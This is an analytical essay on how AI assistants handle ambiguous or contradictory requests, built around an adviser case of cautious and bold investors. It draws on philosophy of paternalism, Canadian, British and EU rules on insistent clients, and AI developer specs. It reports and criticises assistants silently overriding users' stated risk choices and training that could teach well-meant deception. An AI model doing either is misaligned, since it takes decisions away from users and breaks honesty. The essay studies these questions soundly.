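By default, language models usually answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions with several possible meanings, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models recognised that it was 60% to 80% of the time. When given only the question, even the models that asked most often sought clarification in only about 5% of cases.

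More capable models have the same habit. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind and corrected wrong guesses. Both models mostly answered at once, and often guessed wrong. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions, with these results on factual questions:

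| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Conversations with no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Detailed guidance on when and how to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39% |

A simple instruction to ask replaced most of the wrong guesses with nagging. Dutta and colleagues developed the detailed guidance from the mistakes in 600 logged conversations. It worked better, but most conversations still contained at least one fault. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the question.

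Knowing what to ask seems to be a separate skill from answering well. *CLAIM* (2026) cites tests in which models that could solve a fully specified problem often failed to identify what information was missing from an incomplete one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study in which ten models asked too little, especially in longer dialogues, so the pressure to answer may grow as a conversation goes on. The paper also describes agents that invented missing details when they should have asked for them.

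Developers can train models to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) considers cases like a request for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. It rewards a model for asking when the request is ambiguous, and rewards the question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This works when there is a correct answer to check against, but training a model to ask the cautious client about their goal is harder because only the client can say which portfolio was right, and perhaps not until years later.

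Most of these tests also use requests with missing information. The cautious client's profile has an age, a salary, a goal and an answer about risk, so nothing obvious is missing, but these details conflict. Su and Cardie found that models asked even less often when the prompt included relevant background documents, apparently because the extra text made the question look answerable. A completed client form might have the same effect.

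## When a correction overrides the person

An assistant that doesn't ask about a contradiction still has to recommend something. Suppose it discounts the cautious client's answer and puts 17% of their money in stocks, although they ticked "not willing to take any financial risks". Statistically, the 17% corrects for noise in the answer, but the client might describe it as someone else deciding how much risk they should take with their own savings.

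### What counts as an override

An assistant overrides someone when it replaces their judgement with its own on a matter that is theirs to decide. An adviser would override a client, for example, by deciding for them whether a larger pension is worth the worry. Correcting an error in the client's savings total also replaces the client's judgement with the adviser's, but it isn't an override because the correct total isn't a matter of choice.

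Several other responses to the cautious client leave that question with them:

| Response | What the adviser does | Who decides about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows that cash would leave the client $283,000 short | The client |
| Advising against | Says that staying in cash looks like a mistake, and why | The client |
| Correcting a factual error | Explains that one bankruptcy can't wipe out a fund that owns hundreds of companies | The client, with better information |
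| Declining to help | Refuses to draw up an all-cash plan, and says so | The client, who can go elsewhere |
| Overriding | Puts 17% in stocks because similar people usually want some | The adviser |

The boundaries are not always clear. An adviser can pick facts so selectively that only one conclusion seems possible, and a refusal leaves the decision with the client only if the client knows about it and can go elsewhere. Still, there are options besides obeying and stepping in. *Adaptive Capitulation* criticizes current AI training methods for treating the problem as a choice between safety and autonomy and leaving the responses in between largely unspecified.

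Overriding someone isn't necessarily wrong. Most people would approve of hiding a drunk friend's car keys, even though it overrides what the friend wants.

### Autonomy and paternalism

The value at stake is autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with someone's autonomy for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. Applied to an adviser and a client, they are:

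- What the adviser does interferes with the client's liberty or autonomy.
- The adviser does it without the client's consent.
- The adviser does it only because they believe it will benefit the client.

Acting without consent includes cases where the person never objected. A client who doesn't know about silent discounting neither agrees to it nor refuses it, so it can be paternalistic even if no client ever complains. The condition about motive is harder to apply. A firm might discount cautious answers because it earns more from stock funds. That would override the client, but it wouldn't be paternalism by Dworkin's definition.

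The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalists substitute their own, supposedly better, judgement for that of a competent adult, about what to aim for or how to pursue it. This describes an adviser who discounts what a client says fairly well. The adviser treats the client's word as one input among several to their own judgement, even though they forbid nothing and need not lie.

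The usual test case comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because, say, he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back until they found out whether he knew about the damage. If he knew and still wanted to cross, they would let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. He held that when someone is not acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect the voluntary choice that follows.

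Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. Weak paternalists step in only when someone has chosen means likely to defeat their own ends, while strong paternalists also step in when they think the ends are mistaken. This distinction gives limited guidance on the cautious client. Stocks would serve their wish for $500,000 but defeat their wish never to lose money, and the weak paternalist cannot say which end counts.

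Some philosophers reject the presumption in favour of the person's own choice. Conly's *Against Autonomy* argues that people are so often irrational that their choices undercut their own goals, and that governments would often serve those goals better by preventing the choices. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) sets out the two usual replies: permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run, and paternalism violates a right of autonomy even when it works. Arneson doesn't think objections of the second kind succeed, and his *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues that they fail even for people who accept a right to self-determination.

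Neither Conly nor Arneson gives much help to the adviser with the 17%. Conly's case depends on showing that people's choices defeat their goals, but the retest data show only that their answers are noisy. Citizens can also read about a ban and vote against it, so even a reader persuaded by Conly would need another argument for changing someone's portfolio without telling them.

### Having the last word and living by one's own values

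Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, splits autonomy into sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. These two values usually go together.

To show that a person can be overridden without being alienated, Enoch imagines a daughter who is worried about her parent's health and won't pass the salt at dinner. The parent understands her concern and insists, but she still refuses. The parent's deepest values aren't at stake, so there is no alienation. But the parent should have the last word on what goes on their own dinner, and the daughter has taken that away.

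Enoch's medical cases vary the two values separately. One patient refuses a life-saving blood transfusion out of an anxiety they don't identify with. Another refuses because they are a Christian Scientist, a member of a church that objects to medical treatment. If both are conscious, a doctor who treats them anyway violates the sovereignty of both, but does something worse to the believer because the treatment also conflicts with the course they chose for their life. If both are unconscious, neither is making a decision the doctor could overrule. Enoch then sees no serious problem in treating the anxious patient, but the believer's commitments still count against treatment.

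The distinction explains why discounting a person's answer can seem both helpful and presumptuous. If the cautious client's lasting attitude to risk really is a little bolder than the answer they ticked today, a portfolio built on the estimate fits their values better than one built on that answer, but it may still take the final decision away from them.

If the client would have agreed to the adjustment had they known the statistics, Enoch thinks that can help with non-alienation, since what people would agree to on reflection is a fair guide to their deeper values. But it does not address sovereignty. If a decision is mine and I have made it one way, it is irrelevant that I would have made it differently under other conditions. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague who is away from the office would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but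 would resent your taking it without asking.

In medicine, people guess what a patient would choose mainly when the patient can't choose, whereas an adviser can ask the client. Even in medicine, these guesses are unreliable. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* points out that relatives struggle to know what a patient would want, and that many of us don't know what we would want ourselves.

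### The case against silent discounting

The objection to the 17% can now take the form of a short argument:

1. How much risk a client is willing to take is the client's to state.
2. Discounting puts the adviser's estimate in place of what the client stated.
3. The client doesn't know about this and hasn't agreed to it.
4. Silent discounting therefore overrides the client.

Bakshi and colleagues accept the opening claim, and describe how to treat an unreliable answer as a question of autonomy as well as statistics. Someone can be an authority because they know best or because they are entitled to decide. The objection that the retest data show clients to be poor authorities on their own willingness applies only to what they know, because noise in their answers doesn't weaken their right to decide. The daughter may well know more than her parent about salt and blood pressure, but the parent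 is still entitled to decide what to eat for dinner.

A better objection is that ticking a box isn't a decision. The client gives the adviser information, then decides later whether to accept or reject the portfolio. If so, nothing has been overridden yet. This is true for a client who sees "17% stocks", understands that it departs from their answer, and signs, but not for one who assumes that a portfolio based on a "no risk" answer contains no risk. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues more generally that when an AI system acts for someone, keeping the final choice over whether to use its output does not by itself give that person control. Some services also invest the money automatically, so ticking the box is the last decision the client makes.

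The claim that discounting replaces the client's statement also faces a reasonable reply, which is that every adviser has to interpret what clients write. If a client misread a question, correcting the answer carries out the client's will, while following it to the letter would frustrate it. In a similar case from Enoch, a composer seems to have made a mistake in a score, and a musician who corrects it arguably respects the composer's own say over the music. That is no longer plausible once the composer is present and insists that the note is right. The musician may still want to change it, and doing so may even be truer to the composer's style, but the musician can't claim to be deferring to the composer.

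How well the reply defends discounting depends on the evidence behind the correction. The musician relies on the rest of this composer's score. The formula behind the 17% relies mainly on what people of similar age, education and means tend to say, which is more like correcting a score by checking what other composers usually write. An adviser who averages the client's own answers over several years has better evidence.

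The remaining problem is that the client doesn't know about the adjustment, which the firm can fix at any time by telling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, distinguishes several degrees of openness. At the lowest, the client can see the 17% on the page. At the next, they also learn that the firm raised it on purpose and why. At the highest, they learn how the adjustment works: "We moved your answer towards what similar clients say, because people often answer this question differently the next time." If the client knows all this and can easily refuse, the override becomes advice.

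Some evidence suggests that being open about a correction wouldn't ruin its effect, as firms may fear. In a study of end-of-life care by Lowenstein and colleagues (2014), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a default option worked just as well when people knew that somebody had chosen it for its effectiveness. If users aren't told about a correction, they often won't notice it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, found that when the model made decisions or wrote out plans for users, most accepted them with little thought and relatively few pushed back.

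### One ticked box, four clients

The argument still holds only if the client meant the answer. People could tick "not willing to take any financial risks" for different reasons and all get the same correction without being told. The firm in this example puts none of a client's money in stocks if the client refuses risk, and 25% if the client accepts "average" risks.

| Why the client ticked the box | Share of stocks they would choose | What a silent 17% does |
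|---|---|---|
| A slip: they meant "average" risks | 25% | Takes them most of the way to their own choice |
| Settled caution | 0% | Overrides them |
| A recent change of mind | 0% | Overrides today's decision |
| They don't know what inflation does to cash | Unknown until they find out | Decides for them and leaves them ignorant |

The client who slipped is like the composer who wrote a wrong note. They had already decided what they wanted but recorded it wrongly on the form, so the correction brings the portfolio closer to their decision. The adviser was lucky, though, because they would have made the same correction for the other three clients, and asking this client would have led to the full 25%.

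Suppose the settled client watched their parents lose a house to a bad investment and has arranged their life so as never to depend on a market. The correction takes away their say and also works against one of their deepest commitments. A 40% fall in stocks would cost them a modest sum, about $2,500. But they had refused to take that risk, and they will find out they were taking it only after the money is gone.

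A client who has changed their mind is a harder case. They may have thought it through after a parent lost money last winter, or they may be frightened and feel differently by summer, like the patient who refuses a transfusion out of anxiety. Enoch discusses someone deeply committed to Christian Science who, close to death, gives in and asks for blood. Enoch is clear that doctors should give it, possibly because the patient has the last word even against their own principles. By the same reasoning, an adviser who believes the client's older, bolder answer was truer can say so, but may not ignore the new answer.

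Like the man at the bridge, the client who doesn't understand inflation is acting on a false belief. They think money in a savings account keeps its value. If the account pays no interest and prices rise by 2% a year, their $37,000 will buy in 30 years what about $20,400 buys today. Soft paternalism would allow somebody to hold this client back briefly, but only to find out what they know, and only where nobody can simply tell them. Here the adviser can tell them in two sentences. An adviser who silently corrects the plan steers the client to a different choice without telling them what was wrong with the first one.

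It also assumes that this client would want stocks once they learned the truth. They might prefer government bonds that rise with inflation, or decide to save more. Nobody can tell from the ticked box which they would choose, and the client can't know either until they learn the facts.

Defenders of discounting can fairly say that it brings the average client closer to their lasting attitude. But the clients who benefit would lose nothing by being told about the correction, since a client who slipped would agree to it at once. Not telling clients mainly affects those who would have objected, and it overrides them.

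### Holding someone back and pushing them on

The bold client's answer can also be a slip, a settled wish, a recent change or a mistake, such as the belief that markets always recover within a year. The same discount cuts this client's share of stocks from 75% to 35%. If they meant what they ticked, the adviser has replaced their judgement just as much as the cautious client's.

Many people would still feel more comfortable with it. Davies (2017) observes that when someone chooses to risk serious harm, even competently, others often feel both permitted and obliged to intervene. The consequences support that feeling here, because the bold client could lose five years of living expenses on the stocks they want, while the cautious client might lose $2,500 on stocks they don't want.

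Consent also works differently in the two cases. The cautious client has refused permission to put their money in stocks, so an adviser who does it anyway uses their property in a way they ruled out. The bold client has given permission, but that doesn't entitle them to the adviser's services. According to *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020), consent in general can make an act permissible without settling whether anyone ought to do it. A surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate, for example, but isn't obliged to operate because the patient asks.

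An adviser who tells the bold client, "I won't put more than 25% of this in stocks," has declined to help, but the client still has their answer, their money and a choice of other advisers. Another adviser, out of the same caution, might quietly enter 35% and describe the result as "matched to your risk profile." That client doesn't know their answer was overridden, so they have no reason to insist on it, move their money or go to someone else. Holding back is different from pushing on, but an adviser can defend themselves with that difference only if they are open about what they are doing.

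Holding back can also do harm. If the bold client were 34 with a secure job, an assistant that kept them mostly in cash could cost them decades of investment growth, and they might never know.

### Five questions

These cases suggest what to check before calling a correction an override, and how much is wrong with it if it is one.

1. Is the matter the person's to decide?
2. Do they know what the assistant has done?
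3. Can they reverse it before it costs them anything?
4. Are they able to decide?
5. Who bears the loss if it goes badly?

Who has the final say depends on the part of the recommendation. The client decides how much loss they are willing to accept and what they want the money for. How many years of withdrawals $180,000 will cover is a fact, so the adviser can freely correct the client about it. The firm decides which products it will sell. An adviser goes wrong by expressing a view about one part through a change to another, for example by recording a lower willingness to accept losses because the client's capacity for them is low. The record then attributes to the client a view they didn't express, when the adviser could have stated the concern about capacity directly.

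Being able to reverse a correction helps a person only if they know about it in time. The option to change an allocation with one click is of little use to a client who doesn't know that anything needs changing, and using it after a crash won't undo the losses. A firm leaves the decision to the client if it writes to them and waits a week before investing, but not if it invests first and then mentions it in the annual report, even though the client could have sold on any day of the year.

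Soft paternalists make most of their exceptions when a client may not be able to decide. Severe confusion, pressure from a relative or a false belief about what is on offer can mean that a choice isn't fully the client's own, but disagreement with the adviser doesn't.

Paternalism concerns a person's own good, so it matters who bears the loss. If the bold client's spouse will live on the same $180,000, an adviser who urges restraint is partly protecting the spouse, and the client's right to decide about their own life doesn't extend to the spouse's. If only the client stands to lose, the adviser has no one else to protect. A firm that fears a lawsuit has a reason to turn the client away, but not to change the client's answer in secret.

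### Whether higher stakes demand more proof

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about how sure an adviser must be that someone is able to decide. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a sliding scale: the worse the likely result of a patient's choice, the more clearly the patient must show that they can reason about it. On that view, a client may put $500 into a friend's restaurant without being questioned, but the bold client should have to show that they understand what they could lose.

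Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that, under the scale, a patient could count as competent to accept an operation but incompetent to refuse it, although both choices require understanding the same facts. Doctors could then declare patients incompetent for disagreeing with them. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress suggested that the ability a person needs should stay the same, but that others should gather more evidence of it before relying on it when the stakes are higher.

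A simple calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that the client can't really make this decision, *H* the harm that stepping in would prevent, and *W* how bad it is to override someone who can. Stepping in does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *H*)

Suppose overriding a competent client is as bad as losing $10,000. If the client could lose $1,000, the adviser should be at least 91% sure that the client can't decide before overriding them. If the client could lose $64,800, as the bold client could, 13% is enough. A larger possible loss makes smaller doubts about competence worth checking, even though the definition of competence stays the same.

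The argument's weak spot is its assumption that *W* stays fixed. High-stakes decisions tend to be the ones that shape a person's life, and taking one of those away is worse than taking away a decision about lunch. If *W* grows as fast as *H*, the threshold doesn't move, and there is no longer an argument for demanding more proof from the bold client. People who disagree about the sliding scale may actually disagree about how fast *W* grows. Neither extreme seems right, since the wrong of an override surely grows with the importance of the decision, but probably not in proportion to the possible loss.

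In either case, a rash choice can't be taken as proof that the client is unable to choose, or everyone who disagreed with the adviser would fail the test. An assistant can check understanding by asking the bold client what a bad year would do to them. "I could lose about $65,000, which is five years' spending, and I'd have to move in with my sister" is a good answer, whatever they then decide. The cautious client's decision is also a large one, so the same standard should apply. They should be able to say roughly how far short of $500,000 holding cash will leave them.

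### What moves people to override others

None of the five questions is about whether the adviser's judgement is better than the client's, because people who override others nearly always think theirs is better, and there is experimental evidence that this belief is a poor guide.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 people in a Cologne laboratory decide which options a later participant could have. Each option paid one sum that day and another six months later, and taking more money early meant getting less in total. The deciders could write the other person a message or mark an option as inadvisable. They could also remove it. These are the removal rates for one set of options:

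| Paid today | Paid in six months | Deciders who removed the option |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | 5% |
| €2 | €9 | 15% |
| €4 | €2 | 31% |

So almost a third took away the most impatient option when they could have just advised against it. The other participant ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare them any effort or temptation. Across the main rounds, 38% of deciders never removed anything. Those who did believed, for about two thirds of their restrictions, that the smaller set was better for the other person. One wrote, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

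Delaying every payment by a week did not make removals rarer. It should have if the motive was to guard people against the lure of immediate cash, as economists often suppose of such restrictions. The deciders also considered the other person's wishes. They were stricter with people who said they were impatient and often regretted it than with people who were impatient and happy, but there was a limit to how much impatience they would tolerate.

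The deciders' own choices best predicted the restrictions they set. The more patient they were with their own money, the more patience they imposed. Ambuehl and colleagues call this ideals-projective paternalism, in which people act as if their own ideals were, or should be, everybody's. The deciders also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did. As a result, patient deciders set stricter limits than impatient ones but expected to overrule about the same number of people.

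In another condition, the deciders could still interfere, but they had no impatience to disapprove of because both sums arrived the same day. One sum was in a laboratory currency, and the experimenters had assigned each participant a private exchange rate. The share of rounds in which deciders restricted someone and called it helpful fell from 26% to 12%.

The sums were small and the people deciding weren't professional advisers, but the same pattern appeared in their political opinions. Light drinkers supported higher alcohol taxes for people elsewhere more than heavy drinkers did. An adviser who feels sure that the cautious client would be happier with some stocks should at least wonder how much of that certainty comes from having made money from stocks.

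A language model has no savings to generalise from, but it can still apply one idea of a sensible portfolio to everybody, and nobody has shown where that idea comes from. After a warning about noise, for example, clients who had refused all risk went from 4% in stocks to 22%.

### Flattery and well-meant deception

Training could also give an assistant its own motive to mislead people for their benefit. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, start from the familiar problem that language models learn to flatter if developers reward them for answers that users like. Developers could try to fix this by rewarding good results instead, but some lies have good results. Patients follow a treatment more faithfully if their doctor exaggerates how well it works, and someone with a doomed business plan may drop it sooner if the assistant leaves out the encouraging facts. A system that developers grade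 only on results would learn to deceive users in such cases.

Kazeev and Phan call flattery and paternalism mirror images, since a flatterer deceives to win approval and a paternalist deceives to improve outcomes. They propose making honesty a limit on what the assistant may do rather than one more factor to weigh. An assistant that weighs honesty will lie if it loses 10 points for lying but gains 12 for the better outcome. Ruling out lies makes the size of the benefit irrelevant. The assistant can still choose, as an honest doctor does, what to emphasise, how to put it and when to bring it up. If no honest answer will do, it can decline to answer.

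The comparison fits silent correction much better than open paternalism. A seat belt law deceives nobody, and neither does an adviser who openly caps the bold client's stocks. A flattering assistant would tell the cautious client that cash is a great choice and not mention the $283,000, while a paternalistic one would put 17% in stocks and say the portfolio matches their answers. An honest assistant could recommend the same 17%: "You said no risk. I'd suggest a small amount in stocks anyway, because cash alone won't get you to $500,000. If you meant none at all, I'll leave them out."

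## When the person insists: limits, warnings and carrying out the request

If a client turns down an honest recommendation, the adviser still has to decide what to do. Suppose an adviser has shown the bold client that a very bad year could cost them more than five years of withdrawals, and has asked whether they really meant to accept substantial risks. The client says they did, understands the figures, and still wants 95% of their $180,000 in stocks two years before retiring.

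Asking again won't remove this contradiction. The adviser has to refuse, do what the client wants, or do it within limits. Regulators in several countries have written down what a firm should do at this point.

### Canada's lower-of-the-two rule

Canadian investment firms have to work out a risk profile for every client. The country's securities regulators (CSA) and the organisation that supervises its investment dealers (CIRO) explained how in joint notice 31-368, *Client Focused Reforms* (2025). Firms should assess a client's risk tolerance and risk capacity separately, and the profile should reflect the lower of the two. A firm that decides otherwise should record its reasons.

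Suppose an adviser converts each rating into the largest share of stocks it supports. The bold client's answer supports 75% in stocks, but their finances support 25%. The cautious client's answer supports no stocks, but their finances support 75%.

| Rule for combining the ratings | Bold client | Cautious client |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lower | 25% | 0% |
| Take the average | 50% | 38% |
| Take the higher | 75% | 75% |

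CSA and CIRO specifically tell firms to avoid questionnaires that give either kind of client a high risk profile.

Taking the lower rating also keeps some of the noise in clients' answers from affecting the advice. If the bold client's finances limit them to 25%, they get the same portfolio whether they tick "average", "above-average" or "substantial" risks. The cautious client's own answer is the lower rating, so any mistake in it directly affects their portfolio.

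Noise makes the rule a little more cautious than it looks. Suppose a client's attitude and finances both really support 50% in stocks, but each rating is typically off by 10 points in either direction. If the errors are unrelated and follow bell curves, the rule will recommend about 44% on average, because it always uses the lower rating.

CSA and CIRO reviewed 105 firms and found that many had no adequate process for gathering information on clients' risk tolerance and capacity for loss and turning it into a profile. Some still relied on tolerance alone, years after the rules had changed. Others offered clients a single statement that they were both prepared to take a high level of risk and able to withstand the losses. A client who was willing to take the risk but couldn't withstand the losses had no way to agree with only the first half.

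Some firms recorded wealth in bands so wide that a $400,000 investment could have been anywhere from 8% to 40% of a client's financial assets, a range too wide for judging capacity. Other firms did not notice, or at least did not record, conflicts between a client's risk profile and their age or time horizon. The regulators say these faults affected "some" or "many" firms but give no counts, so it's hard to know how often firms miss a conflict like the bold client's.

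### Whether the cap overrides the client

Whether the cap overrides the bold client's wishes depends on who should judge the client's capacity to bear losses. That capacity is partly a matter of fact. With 25% in stocks, a 40% market fall would cost this client $18,000, or a year and a half of withdrawals.

Whether they could bear such a loss is less clearly a fact, because it depends on what kind of life they would find tolerable afterwards. They may know, and the adviser may not, that they would be glad to keep working part-time or could live on much less than $12,000 a year. CSA and CIRO call capacity the more objective of the two ratings, but they criticise firms that judged it from a client's circumstances without asking the client, as well as firms that took the client's word for it without checking. So the bold client can raise the cap by supplying facts that the adviser can verify,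 but not by repeating how much they like risk.

The rule lowers a bold client's profile when their capacity is low, but it never raises a cautious client's profile when their capacity is high. One defence is that taking too little risk is easier to correct than taking too much. A client who holds too few stocks this year can buy more next year, while a 63-year-old without a salary may never rebuild what they lost. Another defence is that only the cautious client has said how their money must not be used.

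The rule leaves people like the cautious client in cash and short of their goal. "Next year" can also turn into 30 years if nobody brings it up. CSA and CIRO expect firms to discuss any inconsistency between a client's risk ratings and objectives, and to document how they resolved it. The firm should therefore talk with the cautious client about the goal, even though the rule excludes stocks they don't want.

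All this limits only what the firm recommends, so it doesn't override the client's wishes if the firm states the cap openly and the client can still buy the stocks some other way. In Canada, clients can often buy them through the same firm.

### When the client gives the order anyway

Canadian rules distinguish a firm's recommendation from a trade that the client directs. If the bold client orders the 95% portfolio, the firm must assess whether the trade suits them and puts their interest first. It doesn't suit them, so the firm must tell them so, explain why, and recommend something suitable instead. If they still want to go ahead, the firm confirms the instruction and records it.

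Many of the firms that CSA and CIRO reviewed didn't know about these steps. Some had exempted small trades from them, which the regulators considered inappropriate. It also isn't enough to note on the file that the trade was the client's idea. If the firm has nothing suitable to offer, it should advise the client not to invest.

The firm's responsibility also continues after the trade. It must include what the client bought in its monitoring and, for an ordinary account, update its information and reassess suitability at least every 36 months. Retirement is one change that should prompt an earlier update. The bold client's insistence at 61 therefore doesn't settle whether the investment is still suitable at 63.

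Britain has a name for people in this position. In the FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients*, the country's financial conduct regulator defines an insistent client as someone who has received a personal recommendation, decides on a different transaction and wants the firm to carry it out. The guidance covers what to do if the firm goes ahead, and doesn't oblige it to. The firm should explain that it hasn't recommended the transaction, why not, how the transaction departs from its recommendation, and what the risks are. For the bold client, that might read:

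> We recommend putting 25% of this money in stocks. You have asked us to put in 95%, and we advise against it. In a very bad year, you could lose about $65,000 of your $180,000. You retire in two years, so you may have no salary left to rebuild your savings.

The client then acknowledges that the transaction goes against the recommendation and that the firm is carrying it out at their request. They should do this in their own words where possible, because that is harder to do without thinking and can reveal a mistake that a signature would not. If the bold client writes, "I'm doing this because the market always recovers within a year," the adviser can correct this false belief, and the client may then stop insisting.

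The FCA, the regulator, gives examples in *Insistent clients* of people who wanted to take money out of a pension against advice. In the good cases, the adviser found out what the client needed the money for. If it was to pay off debts, the adviser helped them book an appointment with Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free debt help. In a poor case, the client got no information about debt counselling, even though debt was probably the reason for the request.

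The bold client may have a similar need behind their wish for substantial risk. If their $180,000 in savings only keeps pace with inflation, they can withdraw $12,000 a year for 15 years, until they are 78. If they want the risk because they are afraid of running out of money, the adviser can discuss working longer, spending less or buying an annuity, which pays an income for life. A frightened client may accept one of these, but a client who simply enjoys the stock market will turn them all down.

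The FCA also criticises advisers who avoid taking a position. In one report, the adviser recommended staying in the pension scheme, but added that the client should leave if any other objective mattered more to them than their retirement income. That left the client to work out what the adviser thought. An AI assistant that lists the pros and cons of a 95% portfolio and ends with "it depends on your priorities" makes the same mistake, because the bold client can't knowingly reject advice they were never given.

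Many investors buy through a website or an app, so they never get a recommendation. Under MiFID II, a firm in the European Union that sells a complex financial product without advice must ask about the client's knowledge and experience. If the answers suggest that the product isn't appropriate, the firm must warn the client. The client can ask to go ahead anyway, and the firm decides whether to accept.

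| | Canada: trade directed by the client | Britain: insistent client | European Union: sale without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm assesses | Whether the trade suits the client | What to recommend, before the client insists | Knowledge and experience |
| What it tells the bold client | That the trade is unsuitable, why, and what would be better | That it advises against the trade, why, and what the risks are | Possibly nothing |
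| What the client does | Confirms the instruction | Acknowledges going against the advice, if possible in their own words | Places the order |

The bold client is an experienced investor, so they may get no warning under the European rule. They know what a stock fund is and how far it can fall. Their problem is that they will soon need the money, and a test of knowledge doesn't detect that.

### What a warning can achieve

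All three approaches rely on warnings or explanations, but neither of the FCA's documents cites any test of whether these change what clients understand or do. The closest evidence from studies of AI assistants is an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which people often accepted recommendations that broke their own stated requirements. Nobody had warned them, so the experiment didn't test explicit warnings, but it suggests that people can overlook a problem that is in front of them.

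A warning's effect is also hard to measure. If 80 out of 100 insistent clients go ahead after reading one, the warning may have failed to inform them, or they may have understood it and still wanted the stocks. To tell which, a firm can randomly assign clients different wordings, ask them afterwards how much they could lose, and compare the answers. The share who cancel is a poor measure on its own, because a warning that frightened everyone out of stocks would score perfectly, even if stocks were a sound choice for some of them.

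How often a service gives warnings affects how much each one means. Suppose one order in ten is unsuitable, and the service warns about 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Half of its warnings will be justified, so a client has good reason to stop and read them. If it warns about every order to be safe, only a tenth will be justified, and a client can't learn from a warning whether their particular order is unsuitable.

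Firms have a reason to warn too much, because a warning on file protects them in a dispute even if the client never read it. An acknowledgement that is meant to be in the client's own words can also protect the firm without showing that the client understood, if the adviser dictates it. The FCA criticises template paragraphs unrelated to the client's circumstances, and praises advisers who used their records of conversations to check what the client had understood.

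### What AI developers have written down

Regulators wrote these steps for the firms they supervise. The nearest equivalent for a general-purpose assistant is the document in which its developer says how it should behave.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values, as well as their literal instructions, because models are taking more consequential actions. This reasoning could easily be used to justify second-guessing the bold client, but the new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. GPT may point out consequences that the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually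 decide as a decision they have already made.

Silent discounting does that. Under the same policy, the assistant should tell the bold client about the $65,000 and then help with the portfolio they asked for.

Other parts of the Spec allow limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct an application within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by both. A broker could therefore cap its assistant's portfolios at 25% in stocks for anyone about to retire, and the bold client couldn't lift the cap by insisting. The Canadian cap is similar but includes a route for trades that the client directs, which the broker would have to add. Under the Spec, models should also consider the circumstances of everyone affected and follow relevant professional norms, which gives an assistant grounds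 to ask about a spouse who will live on the same savings.

When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026 version) asks Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. An unofficial *Glossary* of the constitution's terms describes autonomy as people's right to make their own informed decisions about matters within their life and purview. The bold client's request meets the condition of endangering only themselves if they live alone, but is less clear-cut if they have a spouse.

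The constitution also covers the unstated standards that a response should meet, which the *Glossary* calls background desiderata. The bold client probably won't ask for a fund with low fees, but would be annoyed to get an expensive one. An assistant can fill that gap by picking a cheap fund, but it would be replacing the request if it picked a cautious fund because most 61-year-olds want one.

OpenAI and Anthropic reach similar conclusions about the bold client, though their approaches differ. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules make it easier for the client to predict what the assistant will do, while judgement may work better in a case nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An angry email,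 for instance, is an easy case because the sender might regret it and waiting an hour does almost no harm. The bold client is a harder case because they have already waited and reflected, and still want something that could ruin them.

Microsoft's draft code deals mainly with another kind of control, people's ability to stop the machine. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document about keeping humans in control of very powerful AI, meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. That kind of control doesn't settle whether the client or the broker should have the last word on the client's savings, since both are human.

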